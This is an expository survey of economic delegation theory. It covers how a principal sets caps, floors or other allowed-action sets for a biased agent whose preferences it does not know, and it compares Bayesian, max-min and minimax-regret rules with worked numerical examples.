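# Robust Delegation When the Principal Does Not Know the Agent's Preferences

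## The delegation problem and what the principal may not know

A delegation problem arises when the party with authority over a decision, the principal, lacks the information to make it well, and the party with that information, the agent, wants something somewhat different. For example, a legislature may delegate to the agency that writes its regulations, or a firm to its divisional managers. The principal can decide alone with poor information, or let the agent decide and accept the agent's bias. Delegation theory studies the rules between these extremes, which allow the agent some choices and forbid others.

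Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, describes a school that has a teacher grade a class. The teacher has seen the students' work and the school has not. Both want better students to get better grades, but the teacher may grade too leniently or too harshly, or may fail too many students while also giving too many A's. If the school lets the teacher grade freely, the grades will reflect both the teacher's knowledge and the teacher's bias. Requiring a B for everyone would remove both. The school could also forbid grades below a C, limit the number of A's, or require a certain class average. Which of these rules helps depends on the teacher's bias, which the school may not know.

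### Holmström's model

Bengt Holmström gave the problem its standard form in his thesis in the late 1970s and in *On The Theory of Delegation*, a 1984 book chapter. In the model, the state is a number that the agent sees and the principal does not, such as the quality of a student's work. The action is also a number, such as the grade. Both parties want a higher action when the state is higher. The agent's bias is the distance between the action it wants and the action the principal would want in the same state. The principal announces a delegation set, which is the set of actions the agent may choose from, and the agent picks the one it likes best given the state. The agent's discretion is how much choice the set leaves it.

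The principal must also stick to the rule. This is hard because the agent's choice reveals what the agent knows. A school that knows its teacher marks half a grade too high will want to lower every mark by half a grade. A teacher who expects this will mark higher still, and the marks will soon carry little information. Anesi and Seidmann (2011) point out in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that delegation is equivalent to a game of advice in which the listener commits in advance to a response to each message.

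The principal does not pay the agent according to the action it takes. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, defends this assumption partly because it describes how governments treat judges, regulators and central bankers, and partly because payment has side effects. A judge whose pay rose with the severity of sentences might also rule differently on debatable points of law. Frankel gives a reason that is especially strong when the agent's preferences are unknown. A bonus steers the agent only if the principal knows how the agent weighs money against the decision itself. A righteous teacher would ignore the bonus, while an apathetic one would maximize it before considering the students.

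If a principal asks the agent to report what it has seen and commits to one definite action for each possible report, the principal can get the same outcome by giving the agent a list of allowed actions. The agent knows which action each report leads to, so it sends the report that leads to the action it likes best. If the principal instead offers those same actions as a list, the agent picks the same action in every state. Conversely, any list is a reporting scheme in which the agent's report names an action. This is why *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) can treat a deterministic mechanism as a menu of actions.

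That argument does not depend on the agent's preferences, so it still holds when the principal does not know them. Even if the principal also asked the agent about its preferences, the answers would only select an action from the list. The equivalence is limited to a single decision, a scheme without lotteries, and an agent that already knows the state when it answers. It does not cover an agent that must choose among several delegation sets before it learns the state, or one that must make many decisions, such as grading thirty students.

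### The best rule when the bias is known

Most of this literature starts from a simple example that shows what a good rule can achieve. The state θ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the action and the state. The agent's ideal action is θ + b, where b is a known number between 0 and 1/2.

A principal that decides alone can do no better than to choose 1/2 every time, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the agent full discretion, the action is always b too high and the loss is b². Now let it set a cap c, so that the agent may take any action up to c. In states below c − b the agent takes its favourite action and the principal loses b². In higher states the agent stops at the cap and the principal loses (c − θ)². Adding up over all states gives

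Expected loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. Substituting that cap into the formula gives b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) states a condition that explains why the best cap is 1 − b. The best cap is the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the state was high enough for the cap to bind. A cap of 1 − b binds in states from 1 − 2b to 1, and the midpoint of that range is 1 − b.

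The table gives the losses for three sizes of bias. The last column, the surplus share, measures how far the cap moves the principal from no delegation (0%) to the first best (100%), the outcome the principal would choose if it could see the state.

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion | Surplus share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 90% |
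| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.0625 | 0.083 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 10% |

The cap helps most when the bias is moderate. At b = 1/4, it removes a third of the loss under full discretion. When the bias is small, the cap adds little because full discretion already does nearly as well. At b = 0.4, the loss under full discretion is almost twice the loss with no delegation, and even the best cap recovers only a tenth of what the principal could gain from the agent's knowledge.

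A more complicated set of allowed actions does no better than a cap. Adding a floor is useless because the agent never wants to go too low. A gap, meaning a forbidden range with allowed actions on both sides, does harm. An agent whose favourite action lies in the lower half of the gap moves down to its edge, which the principal likes, but an agent whose favourite lies in the upper half moves up by just as much. When all states are equally likely, the two shifts cancel on average but add scatter, which raises a squared loss. Lotteries don't help either, because drawing the agent below its favourite action requires making higher requests riskier, and the principal bears that risk too. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved that the cap beats every other scheme in which the agent reports and the principal responds, including at random. They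 also found that for a bias above 1/2, the principal should fix the action at 1/2 and ignore the agent.

The same example shows how much the principal gains from commitment. Without commitment, the agent can only give advice. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) explains that the agent can then credibly say only which of several ranges the state falls in, and that each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. With two ranges, the lower one has width 1/2 − 2b, which is zero at b = 1/4. At or above that value of b, a single round of advice carries no information and the principal is back at a loss of 0.083, which at b = 1/4 is twice its loss under the cap. A neutral mediator who filters the agent's messages and makes a non-binding recommendation can help, but by the formula of Goltsman and colleagues the loss at b = 1/4 is still at least 0.0625.

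The cap 1 − b falls as the bias grows, so an agent closer to the principal gets more discretion. This is called the ally principle, and Armstrong credits Holmström with a more general proof of it for interval delegation, where the agent may take any action between a floor and a cap. But Anesi and Seidmann replaced the example's continuum of states with a finite number of evenly spaced ones, keeping everything else the same, and found that a slightly larger bias generally does not shrink the best delegation set. It may instead shift all the allowed actions upward.

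The absence of gaps is also fragile. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a counterexample which, in the notation used here, has a bias of 0.1 and a state that is either 0.4 or 0.9 with equal chance. If the principal allows only the actions 0.4 and 0.9, it gets its first best, because the agent chooses 0.4 in the low state, where it would prefer 0.5, and 0.9 in the high state, where it would prefer 1.0. The best cap leaves the principal with an expected loss of 0.005, because any cap that permits 0.9 in the high state also permits 0.5 in the low one.

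### Four kinds of ignorance

Everything so far has assumed that the principal knows b and knows that the agent minds squared distance. Suppose it does not.

The principal may be unsure of the size of the agent's bias. Suppose it sets the cap at 0.75, the right level for b = 1/4. If the agent has no bias, the principal loses about 0.005 from a cap it didn't need. If the bias is 1/2, the principal loses about 0.109 and would have done better to decide alone. Armstrong's speed-limit example has the same structure, since one limit applies to careful and reckless drivers alike. His model shows how the right amount of discretion changes with the principal's trust in the agent.

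The principal may also not know the direction of the bias. A cap of 0.75 does nothing against an agent that wants to go 1/4 too low, since such an agent never wants an action above 0.75. In the example, however, not knowing the direction does not increase the loss if the principal is uncertain about nothing else. Suppose the principal knows that the bias is 1/4 in one direction or the other, and adds a floor at 0.25 to the cap at 0.75. Only the cap constrains an agent that leans high, since it never wants an action below 0.25, and only the floor constrains an agent that leans low. The loss is 0.042 either way. The problem is harder when both size and direction are in doubt, or when the bias changes sign from case to case, as with the teacher who is too hard on weak students and too generous to strong ones.

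The principal may also not know how the agent ranks the remaining options once its favourite is forbidden. Anesi and Seidmann describe judges who instruct a jury not to convict on a lesser charge as a compromise when the evidence on the graver one is unclear. Jurors who would have liked the compromise must acquit or convict on the graver charge, and a judge who does not know which of the two they dislike more cannot predict the effect of the instruction. Jia's two-point set has the same problem. If the agent minds each unit of shortfall more than four times as much as a unit of excess, then in the low state, where it wants 0.5, it will choose 0.9 over 0.4. The principal's expected loss rises from zero to 0.125, double what it would lose by fixing the action itself. Under a cap of 0.9, the same agent takes 0.5. Under any interval rule, an agent with a single favourite action, and less liking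 for actions further from it on either side, chooses the nearest permitted point, however lopsided its preferences are.

Last, the principal may not know how the agent trades one decision against another, a problem that arises only when the agent makes several decisions under one rule. Suppose the school fixes the class average. A teacher who is equally lenient with every student can no longer raise everyone's grades, and will divide the grades as the school would. But a teacher who would like to give every student a B can meet the same average while ignoring the differences between students.

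Results on robust delegation can look contradictory when they differ only in which items on this list the principal does not know. Frankel recommends a fixed total when the school knows that the teacher's bias is constant but not its size or sign, and a forced ranking when the school knows only that the teacher wants better students to get better grades. Jia studies a separate problem, in which the agent's preferences are known but the distribution of the state is uncertain.

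The principal also needs a standard for choosing a rule when it does not know which agent it faces. A Bayesian rule has the best average result under a probability distribution over the agent's preferences. A max-min rule has the best worst-case result over all the agents the principal thinks possible. A minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest shortfall from what the principal could have got had it known the agent's preferences.

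The Bayesian standard is traditional in this field. It assumes that policymakers hold beliefs about every source of uncertainty, as Zhang and Zhou (2025) note. Frankel uses the max-min standard but applies the worst case only to the agent's preferences, so his school still averages over how good the students might be. He doubts that a principal could easily write down a probability distribution over agents that may differ in so many ways.

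## How doubt about the bias changes the amount of discretion

Holmström's principal knows the agent's preferences, but the principal in Armstrong's model knows only how likely the agent is to want each action in each state, and chooses the limits that work best on average. A probability distribution over agents is easier to write down when they differ in only one respect, such as the size of their bias.

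### Armstrong's theorem

Armstrong describes the agent by a function G(d, θ), the probability that an agent left alone would choose action d or a lower one when the state is θ. If a school thinks half of all teachers would give a certain essay a B or less, G equals one half for that grade and essay. The function does not record why the teachers differ, and some may be lenient and others careless. Armstrong notes that his result also covers agents who share the principal's aims but make mistakes.

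The agent must be more likely to want a high action when the state is high. If the opposite were true, the principal should give no discretion. Armstrong also restricts the principal to choosing among intervals of actions, partly because the general problem is technically difficult. An agent whose favourite action lies outside the interval takes the nearer end of the interval.

This makes the problem much simpler, because the principal can choose the floor and the cap separately. Moving the cap changes the outcome only when the agent wants more than the cap, and moving the floor changes it only when the agent wants less than the floor. The expected payoff from the interval is therefore the payoff from the floor alone, plus the payoff from the cap alone, minus the payoff from full discretion.

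Armstrong proves that when the cap and the floor are chosen separately, the floor never ends up above the cap. Let d* be the action the principal would take if the principal decided alone, which is 1/2 in the running example. Suppose the cap is below d*. If the cap stopped the agent equally often in every state, raising it would help, because d* is the best fixed action. But the cap stops the agent more often in high states, where the principal gains most from a higher action, so the case for raising it is even stronger. The best cap is therefore never below d*, and by the same argument the best floor is never above d*.

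If the agent never wants less than the principal's ideal action, the principal should remove the minimum on the agent's actions. For example, a government that worries only about reckless driving needs no minimum speed limit. Similarly, Armstrong suggests that maximum sentences are more common than minimum ones because legislators may fear over-zealous judges more than timid ones.

His main result compares two agents, with behaviour functions G and Ĝ. The first is more reliable than the second if, in every state,

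- Ĝ(d, θ) ≥ G(d, θ) for every action d below the principal's ideal action, and
- Ĝ(d, θ) ≤ G(d, θ) for every action d above it.

The less reliable agent is at least as likely as the more reliable one to want an action below any given cutoff that is under the ideal action, and at least as likely to want an action above any given cutoff that is over it. Proposition 1 states that the best interval for the less reliable agent then lies inside the best interval for the more reliable one, and that the principal does better with the more reliable agent.

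The proof starts with a small increase in the floor from some action d. The increase changes the outcome when the agent would have gone lower, which helps in states where the principal wants more than d and hurts in states where the principal wants less. The less reliable agent would go lower more often in the first kind of state and less often in the second, so raising the floor helps the principal more with that agent, whatever the starting point. Lowering the cap also helps more with the less reliable agent, by a symmetric argument.

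Suppose now that the agent has a fixed bias b that is independent of the state. One agent is less reliable than another if its bias is at least as likely to exceed any given size in either direction. Many pairs of agents cannot be ranked this way. For example, compare an agent whose bias is certainly 1/4 with one whose bias is either 0 or 1/2. The second is more likely to have a bias above 0.3 but less likely to have one above 0.1, so the theorem does not determine which should get more discretion.

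### A bias of unknown size

The running example can rank those two agents. Let the bias be zero or positive, and suppose for now that it never exceeds the cap c. For each value of b, the expected loss is the one derived earlier for a known bias. Averaging it over b gives

Expected loss = c·E[b²] − (2/3)·E[b³] + (1 − c)³/3.

The derivative with respect to c is E[b²] − (1 − c)², so the best cap is

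c = 1 − √E[b²].

The cap is 1 − √E[b²], which equals 1 − b when the bias is known. Since E[b²] is the squared mean of the bias plus its variance, more doubt lowers the cap even when the average bias stays the same. For example, with an average bias of 1/4, the cap is 0.75 if the bias is known, 0.711 if b is uniform on [0, 1/2] (so E[b²] = 1/12), and 0.646 if b is 0 or 1/2 with equal chance.

Variance matters because a more biased agent runs into the cap more often. With a squared loss, the best cap equals the average state over all the cases in which it stops the agent. For the agent whose bias is 0 or 1/2, a cap of 0.75 stops the unbiased type only in states above 0.75, but it stops the biased type in all states above 0.25. The biased type therefore accounts for three quarters of the cases in which the cap stops the agent. Across both types, the average state in these cases is 0.69, so a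 cap of 0.75 is too high.

Doubt about the bias changes the principal's loss less than it changes the cap. When b is uniform on [0, 1/2], the best cap gives an expected loss of 0.0465, while a cap of 0.75, set for the average bias, gives 0.0469. Full discretion would give an expected loss of 0.083, the same as no delegation.

Two groups of agents can also have the same best cap but give the principal different expected losses. Suppose three in four agents have no bias and one in four has a bias of 1/2. Then E[b²] is 1/16, and the best cap is 0.75, the same as for a known bias of 1/4. But the expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.042 for the known bias. The principal sets the same cap in both cases, although most agents in the mixed group would do exactly what it wants without one.

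The formula needs a correction when some agents have a bias larger than the cap. Such an agent takes the cap in every state, so any further bias makes no difference. The condition for the best cap becomes

(1 − c)² = E[min(b, c)²].

Suppose nine agents in ten have no bias and the tenth always wants the highest action it can get. The best cap is 0.76 and the loss is 0.019, whether the tenth agent's bias is 1 or 1,000. A small chance of an extreme agent therefore reduces the others' discretion but leaves them most of it. This holds only if the principal knows that the chance is small. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal has no probabilities and guards against the worst case, so it sets the rule for the largest possible bias.

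Armstrong assumed that the principal offers an interval, and in this example the principal has no reason to offer anything else. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) studies a uniform state and an upward bias of unknown size. It proves that a single cap for all agents is best if the principal's loss rises steeply enough with the distance between the action and the principal's ideal, as squared distance does. A gap in the permitted actions adds scatter to the action whatever the agent's bias, so a principal that dislikes scatter can reject gaps without knowing the bias. With a flatter loss, such as absolute distance, offering the agent a choice among several sets of permitted actions can do better than a single cap.

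### A bias of unknown direction

The previous section showed that a principal loses nothing by not knowing the sign of a bias of 1/4, because each limit constrains only one type of agent. The same is true for any known size B up to 1/2 if the principal allows the interval from B to 1 − B. The loss is B² − (4/3)B³ for either sign, the same as under the best rule for that type. No rule can do better, so this interval is optimal however likely each sign is.

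This works only if the two possible biases are the same size. If the bias is either +0.4 or −0.1, the cap that suits the +0.4 agent is 0.6. The −0.1 agent wants actions up to 0.9, so that cap would hold it to 0.6 in every state above 0.7, where the action it prefers is already too low.

The same conflict arises when the principal knows neither the size nor the direction. Let b be uniform on [−B, B], with B below 1/2, and write x for 1 − c, the distance of the cap from the top. An agent runs into the cap in some states if its bias is above −x, and each such agent adds b² − x² to the slope of the expected loss. Adding these up from −x to B and setting the total to zero gives

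B³ + x³ = 3x²(B + x).

Dividing both sides by B + x leaves B² − Bx − 2x² = 0, whose positive solution is x = B/2. The best cap is therefore 1 − B/2 and, by symmetry, the best floor is B/2.

In *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, Laussel and Long (2019) derive this interval in a model of constitutions and prove that it beats every other delegation set. Their principal is the median voter, who writes the constitution without knowing the views of future officeholders. For example, the state might be the size of a foreign threat and the action the defence budget. They cite Germany's constitutional limit on the federal structural deficit, 0.35% of GDP outside emergencies, as a real example of such a rule. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet also find that the best limits on an executive are a cap and a floor when nobody knows which faction will hold power.

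The limits bind only at the extremes. If the agent's favourite action is w, the state could be anywhere between w − B and w + B. When w is at least B away from both ends of the scale, all these states are possible and equally likely, so the average state is w and the principal has no reason to refuse the action. When w is above 1 − B, the states beyond 1 are impossible, so the average state is lower than w. The best cap is still higher than 1 − B, because actions just above that point are only slightly too high on average.

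The interval has width 1 − B, so it shrinks as doubt about the bias grows. Laussel and Long also find that a wider range of possible states widens the interval by the same amount. Armstrong thought this second effect plausible but could not establish it without strong extra assumptions.

In all five cases in the table, a principal that learned the bias before setting the rule would lose 0.0417 on average, so any loss above that comes from not knowing the bias.

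| Bias | Allowed actions | Expected loss | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Up to 0.75 | 0.0417 | 50% |
| 1/4 or −1/4 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.0417 | 50% |
| Uniform on [0, 1/2] | Up to 0.711 | 0.0465 | 44% |
| Uniform on [−1/2, 1/2] | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.0482 | 42% |
| 0 or 1/2, equal chance | Up to 0.646 | 0.0539 | 35% |

Not knowing the size of the bias raises the loss more here than not knowing its direction. When the size is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2, adding doubt about the direction raises the loss only from 0.0465 to 0.0482 and loosens the cap from 0.711 to 0.75. The cap now stops some agents that lean slightly low, but only in the highest states, where the principal wants them to choose higher actions.

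Armstrong also suggests consulting several agents who lean in different directions and averaging their recommendations. If their biases scatter around zero, the average recommendation is less biased than a typical member's, so the principal can allow the group more discretion. He offers this as one argument for letting a committee set interest rates. He does not work out whether members would exaggerate their views to pull the average their way.

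### Delegating or asking for advice

A principal that cannot enforce a cap can still either hand over the decision completely or keep it and ask the agent for advice. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares the two and finds that delegation is better if the conflict of interest is small relative to the principal's uncertainty about the state.

The running example shows this for a known bias. When b is below 1/4, the agent can credibly report which of two ranges the state lies in. If the principal responds with the midpoint of the reported range, its expected loss is b² + 1/48. Under full discretion the expected loss is b², which is lower by 1/48. More detailed advice is possible when b is below 1/12, but the expected loss is still above b². When b is above 1/4, advice conveys no information, and full discretion remains better until b reaches 0.289.

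Doubt about the bias can reverse this ranking. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) found in *Communication Breakdown* that a principal who is unsure of an expert's bias may do better to keep control and ask for advice than to delegate. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) report in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that Dessein's own paper already allowed for this, since either option can be better when the conflict depends on something only the agent knows.

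Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 1/4 or −1/4, and the agent may say only "high" or "low". It says "high" when its favourite action is above 1/2, which happens in states above 1/4 if its bias is 1/4 and in states above 3/4 if its bias is −1/4. The average state is 0.6875 after "high" and 0.3125 after "low", so the principal takes those actions. Its expected loss is 0.048, compared with 0.0625 under full discretion. If the principal had known that the bias was 1/4, no advice would have been credible, because the agent would have had too strong a reason to say "high". When the bias may go either way, the principal has no reason to discount one answer more than the other. If the bias is equally likely to be B or −B, this arrangement gives a smaller expected loss than full discretion whenever B is between about 0.197 and 1/2.

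A principal who can commit to a rule can do better than by relying on advice. Allowing only the actions 0.3125 and 0.6875 would give the same result as the advice, while allowing any action from 0.25 to 0.75 would lower the loss to 0.042. Doubt about the direction of the bias is therefore a reason to prefer advice to unlimited delegation, but not to delegation within limits.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested these choices in a laboratory. A worker knew which of four states had occurred, and the manager did not. In three of the states, both preferred the same one of three projects, A, B or C. In the fourth, the manager preferred A and the worker preferred C, with B as a compromise. The experimenters varied the chance of this conflict. The manager could keep the decision and receive a message from the worker, or delegate and forbid some projects. In theory, a manager who delegates should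 allow all three projects if the chance of conflict is below 30%, forbid C if it is between 30% and about 48%, and allow only A if it is higher.

Managers who delegated set tighter limits when conflict was more likely, as Armstrong's theorem suggests. But the chance of conflict had no consistent effect on whether managers delegated at all, and many preferred to ask for advice. Workers usually told the truth when the two sides' interests matched and distorted it when they did not, so their messages were more informative than in the game's simplest equilibria.

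### When few states break the ally principle

Armstrong's theorem is a version of the ally principle for agents with unknown preferences. In Anesi and Seidmann's counterexamples, the agent's preferences are known, there are few states, and the principal may choose any delegation set, including one with gaps.

Suppose the state is 0, 1/2 or 1, each equally likely. If the agent's bias b is at most 1/4, the principal can allow only those three actions and get its first best. In state 0, for example, the agent's favourite action is b, which is at least as close to 0 as to 1/2, so the agent is willing to choose 0. If b is above 1/4, the agent would choose 1/2 in state 0 and 1 in state 1/2. To prevent this, the principal must move the allowed actions so that the midpoint of each neighbouring pair is at least the agent's favourite action in the lower of the two corresponding states. By Anesi and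 Seidmann's formulas, the best set is {0.033, 0.567, 1.033} for a bias of 0.3 and {0.1, 0.7, 1.1} for a bias of 0.4.

The more biased agent still has three actions to choose from, all higher than the less biased agent's, and the variance of the action it takes is slightly higher. The set loses its highest action only when the bias passes 1/2. It loses its highest remaining action at 3/4, where the principal stops delegating.

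This result depends on the spacing between the states. The agent's favourite actions are as far apart as the states are, so the principal can leave out the actions in between and make the agent choose between one action below its favourite and another at least as far above it. With a continuum of states, there is always some state in which the agent's favourite lies just above the middle of a gap, and the agent then chooses the higher action. As the number of states grows, the best set approaches Holmström's interval. With 101 states, the set loses an action each time the bias rises by 0.005, so the ally principle fails only for very small changes in the bias.

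Part of the principle holds even with few states. Anesi and Seidmann prove that the principal always prefers a less biased agent, and that if bias increases enough to remove an action from the set, the range between the lowest and highest actions the agent takes also narrows.

These sets also work well only if the principal knows the bias almost exactly. The set {0.1, 0.7, 1.1} leaves an agent with a bias of 0.4 indifferent between 0.1 and 0.7 in state 0, and between 0.7 and 1.1 in state 1/2. If the bias is 0.41 instead, the agent takes the higher action in both states, and the principal's expected loss rises from 0.02 to 0.287, well above the 0.167 from always choosing 1/2. The best cap for a bias of 0.4 is 0.75, which gives an expected loss of 0.095 if the principal is right about the bias and 0.098 if the bias is 0.41. Armstrong's argument is a state-by-state comparison of agents, so the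 ally principle also holds with three states for caps like this one. The best cap falls from 1 for a bias of 0.3 to 0.75 for a bias of 0.4.

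## Choosing a rule by average, worst case or regret

The caps calculated so far for an unknown bias depend on how likely the principal thinks each bias is. Suppose the principal has no such probabilities and knows only that the bias b lies between 0 and some limit B, which is at most 1/2. It still knows that every state is equally likely.

### Two caps that need no probabilities

As before, write x for 1 − c. For an agent with bias b, the expected loss derived earlier becomes

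Expected loss = b²(1 − x) − (2/3)b³ + x³/3.

The derivative of the loss with respect to b is 2b(c − b), which is positive until b reaches the cap c, after which more bias changes nothing. So under any cap, no agent causes a larger loss than the one with bias B. The max-min rule is therefore the principal's best rule for that agent, a cap of 1 − B, which keeps the loss to at most B² − (4/3)B³.

Subtracting b² − (4/3)b³, the loss under the best cap for a known bias, gives

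Regret = (1/3)(x − b)²(x + 2b).

Regret is zero when b = x, because the cap is then right for that agent's bias, and it grows as b moves away from x in either direction. It therefore peaks at b = 0 or b = B. With an unbiased agent, regret is x³/3, the loss from a cap the principal didn't need. With the most biased agent, it is (1/3)(B − x)²(x + 2B), the loss from a cap that is too loose. Tightening the cap raises the first and lowers the second, so the maximum regret is lowest where the two are equal. Equating them and cancelling x³ gives 3B²x = 2B³, so x = 2B/3. The minimax-regret cap is 1 − 2B/3, and regret never exceeds 8B³/81.

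The table compares the rules for B = 1/2. It includes the cap of 0.711, which is best on average if b is uniform on [0, 1/2].

| Rule | Loss if b = 0 | Loss if b = 1/4 | Loss if b = 1/2 | Largest regret | Average loss if b is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action fixed at 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Cap of 0.5 (max-min) | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 |
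| Cap of 0.667 (minimax regret) | 0.0123 | 0.0436 | 0.0957 | 0.0123 | 0.0471 |
| Cap of 0.711 (uniform prior) | 0.0080 | 0.0421 | 0.1025 | 0.0192 | 0.0465 |
| Best cap for each b | 0 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.0417 |

The max-min cap beats the minimax-regret cap only if the agent's bias b is above 0.42. It leaves the principal 0.012 better off with the most biased agent and 0.029 worse off with an unbiased one. The minimax-regret cap is close to the Bayesian cap, and if the uniform prior is correct, using it instead of the Bayesian cap leaves the principal only 0.0006 worse off on average.

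### The agents that decide the result

The max-min cap depends only on B. Suppose the principal first considers only biases up to 1/4, then accepts that a bias of 1/2 is just possible. Its max-min cap falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and its minimax-regret cap falls from 0.833 to 0.667. If a Bayesian principal starts with a uniform prior on [0, 1/4] and then assigns a probability of 1% to a bias of 1/2, its cap falls only from 0.856 to 0.848.

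A max-min principal must therefore judge which agents are too improbable to consider, and it then acts as if it were certain that b = B. The minimax-regret cap also matches a prior, with probability 5/9 on b = 0 and 4/9 on b = B, but it is less sensitive to extreme agents. Even if the principal allows for biases of any size, the minimax-regret cap never falls below 0.63 (the cube root of 1/4), because increasing the bias beyond the cap does no further harm.

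Regret is not always the more moderate criterion. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) considers a seller who knows only the range of values a buyer might place on an item. Suppose that range is 1 to 100. To be sure of a sale, the max-min seller charges 1 and may miss out on 99. The minimax-regret seller draws a price at random between about 37 and 100, which limits the regret to about 37, but a buyer who values the item at less than that buys nothing. Hartline prefers to guarantee a fraction of the best attainable revenue, here about 18% whatever the buyer's value. That measure does not suit losses in the running example, because the best attainable loss with an unbiased agent is zero and every cap below 1 would therefore count as infinitely bad.

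The result also depends on the benchmark used to measure regret. *Delegation without Priors* compares the principal with one who sees the state. A principal who sees the state loses nothing, so regret equals the loss, and minimizing the largest regret is the same as max-min. With this benchmark, both criteria would give a cap of 1 − B in the running example. The cap of 1 − 2B/3 is looser because the principal counts only the loss it could have avoided by knowing the bias.

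The same paper also applies the worst case to the state. If the bias is 1/4 and the principal has no idea which states are likely, any fixed delegation set that lets the action vary with the state has a loss of at least 1/16 in some state. Full discretion and every cap between 0.75 and 1 have a worst-case loss of exactly 1/16. The calculation that made 0.75 the best cap averaged over states, so it does not apply here.

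### Rules that tie

Fixing the action at 1/2 and capping it at 1/2 have the same worst case, a loss of 0.0833 when b = 1/2. The cap does better for every smaller bias, but a principal who looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer it. Such a principal would also see no harm in adding a floor anywhere up to 1/2, although with an upward bias a floor can only increase the loss.

Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, finds such ties among max-min rules in several standard problems and credits Tilman Börgers with the objection that max-min can select a rule that another rule matches or beats in every case. One remedy is to discard such rules. Another, called leximin, is to compare the second-worst cases when the worst cases are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. Other economists choose among the max-min rules using a best guess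 about how likely each case is. *Robust Procurement* (2025) applies this approach to buying from a supplier with unknown costs and proves that, whenever its main rule has the best guarantee, no other rule dominates it.

All of these remedies favour the cap of 1/2 over the fixed action, but none of them supports a higher cap, because they compare only rules with the same worst-case loss and any higher cap has a slightly larger one. A principal willing to accept a slightly weaker guarantee could lower its average loss. For example, if it accepted a worst-case loss of up to 0.09 and otherwise relied on the uniform prior, it would set the cap at 0.62, and its average loss would fall from 0.0625 to 0.049.

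Breaking ties cautiously can also have severe effects. In Kambhampati's model of a firm that sells a public good, such as a park, leximin leads the firm to withhold the good to charge more. As the population grows, the firm provides the good with appreciable probability only when nearly everyone values it highly.

### When the principal does not know the options

Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, study a principal who does not know which actions are available. A firm's division knows which investment projects exist, but headquarters does not. The division proposes a project, and headquarters approves or rejects it. Headquarters can see what a proposed project is worth to both sides, so it has no doubt about the division's preferences. The problem is that the division can hide projects, though it cannot invent them. Headquarters' regret is the value of the best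 available project minus the value it expects to get.

Each project is worth between 0 and 1 to headquarters and between some minimum m and 1 to the division. A rejection is worth nothing to either. Suppose m is zero and the division may propose only one project. Consider a project worth 1 to the division and 1/2 to headquarters. If headquarters would approve it, the division will propose it even when it also has a project worth 1 to headquarters and nothing to itself, and the regret is then 1/2. If headquarters would reject it, the regret is also 1/2 when no other project is available. Approving it with some probability does not help, because the division would still prefer a chance of approval to proposing a project that gives it nothing.

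Therefore, no rule can keep regret below 1/2 in every case. Headquarters can limit regret to 1/2 with an ordinary delegation set, approving every project worth at least 1/2 to headquarters and rejecting the rest.

Lotteries help when the division gains something from every project. If m is 1/2, headquarters should approve every project worth at least 2/3 to it. It should approve any other project with probability equal to 1/2 divided by its worth to the division. The division then expects 1/2 from each of these weaker projects, so it has no reason to hide the one that headquarters likes best. The largest regret falls to 1/3. In general it is (1 − m)/(2 − m), if projects can be worth nothing to headquarters.

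Letting the division propose several projects reduces the largest regret to 1/4, even when m is zero. If the division proposes one project, worth v to headquarters, headquarters approves it for certain when v is at least 3/4 and with probability 1/[4(1 − v)] otherwise. If the division proposes several, headquarters promises the division the highest expected payoff it could have got by proposing just one of them. Among the lotteries over the proposals that keep this promise, headquarters then chooses the one that is best for itself.

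In the example above, the division can get 1/2 by proposing only its favourite project, which headquarters approves half the time. If it also reveals the project worth 1 to headquarters, headquarters picks each project half the time, so the division still gets 1/2 and headquarters gets 3/4 instead of 1/4. Headquarters' regret is 1/4 whether or not the second project exists. Guo and Shmaya prove that two proposals are enough for this guarantee, and suggest that this helps explain why search committees put forward several finalists for a deanship.

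Headquarters has to judge the lottery before the draw. If it measured regret after the draw, lotteries would not help, and the best guarantee would return to 1/2 even with several proposals. The regret criterion also leaves ties between rules here. Guo and Shmaya break them by discarding dominated rules and then choosing the rule the division likes best.

### When the truth lies just outside the admitted set

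A worst-case guarantee covers only the possibilities that the principal has allowed for. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) examines what happens when the truth is slightly different, and one of its examples is Guo and Shmaya's rule for single proposals. Suppose headquarters believes that every project is worth at least 1/2 to the division, but one project is worth 0.49 to the division, just 0.01 below that minimum, and 1 to headquarters. The division's only other project is worth 1 to itself and nothing to headquarters. Headquarters would approve this second project half the time, which gives the division an expected payoff of 0.5, more than the 0.49 it could get from the first. The division therefore proposes the second project, and the regret is 1 instead of at most 1/3.

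Ball and Kattwinkel also describe a seller who knows only the median value that buyers place on a good. If the median is 100, a price of 100 guarantees an average revenue of 50, because at least half of the buyers will pay. But if the median is really 99, the seller may find no buyer at 100 and earn nothing.

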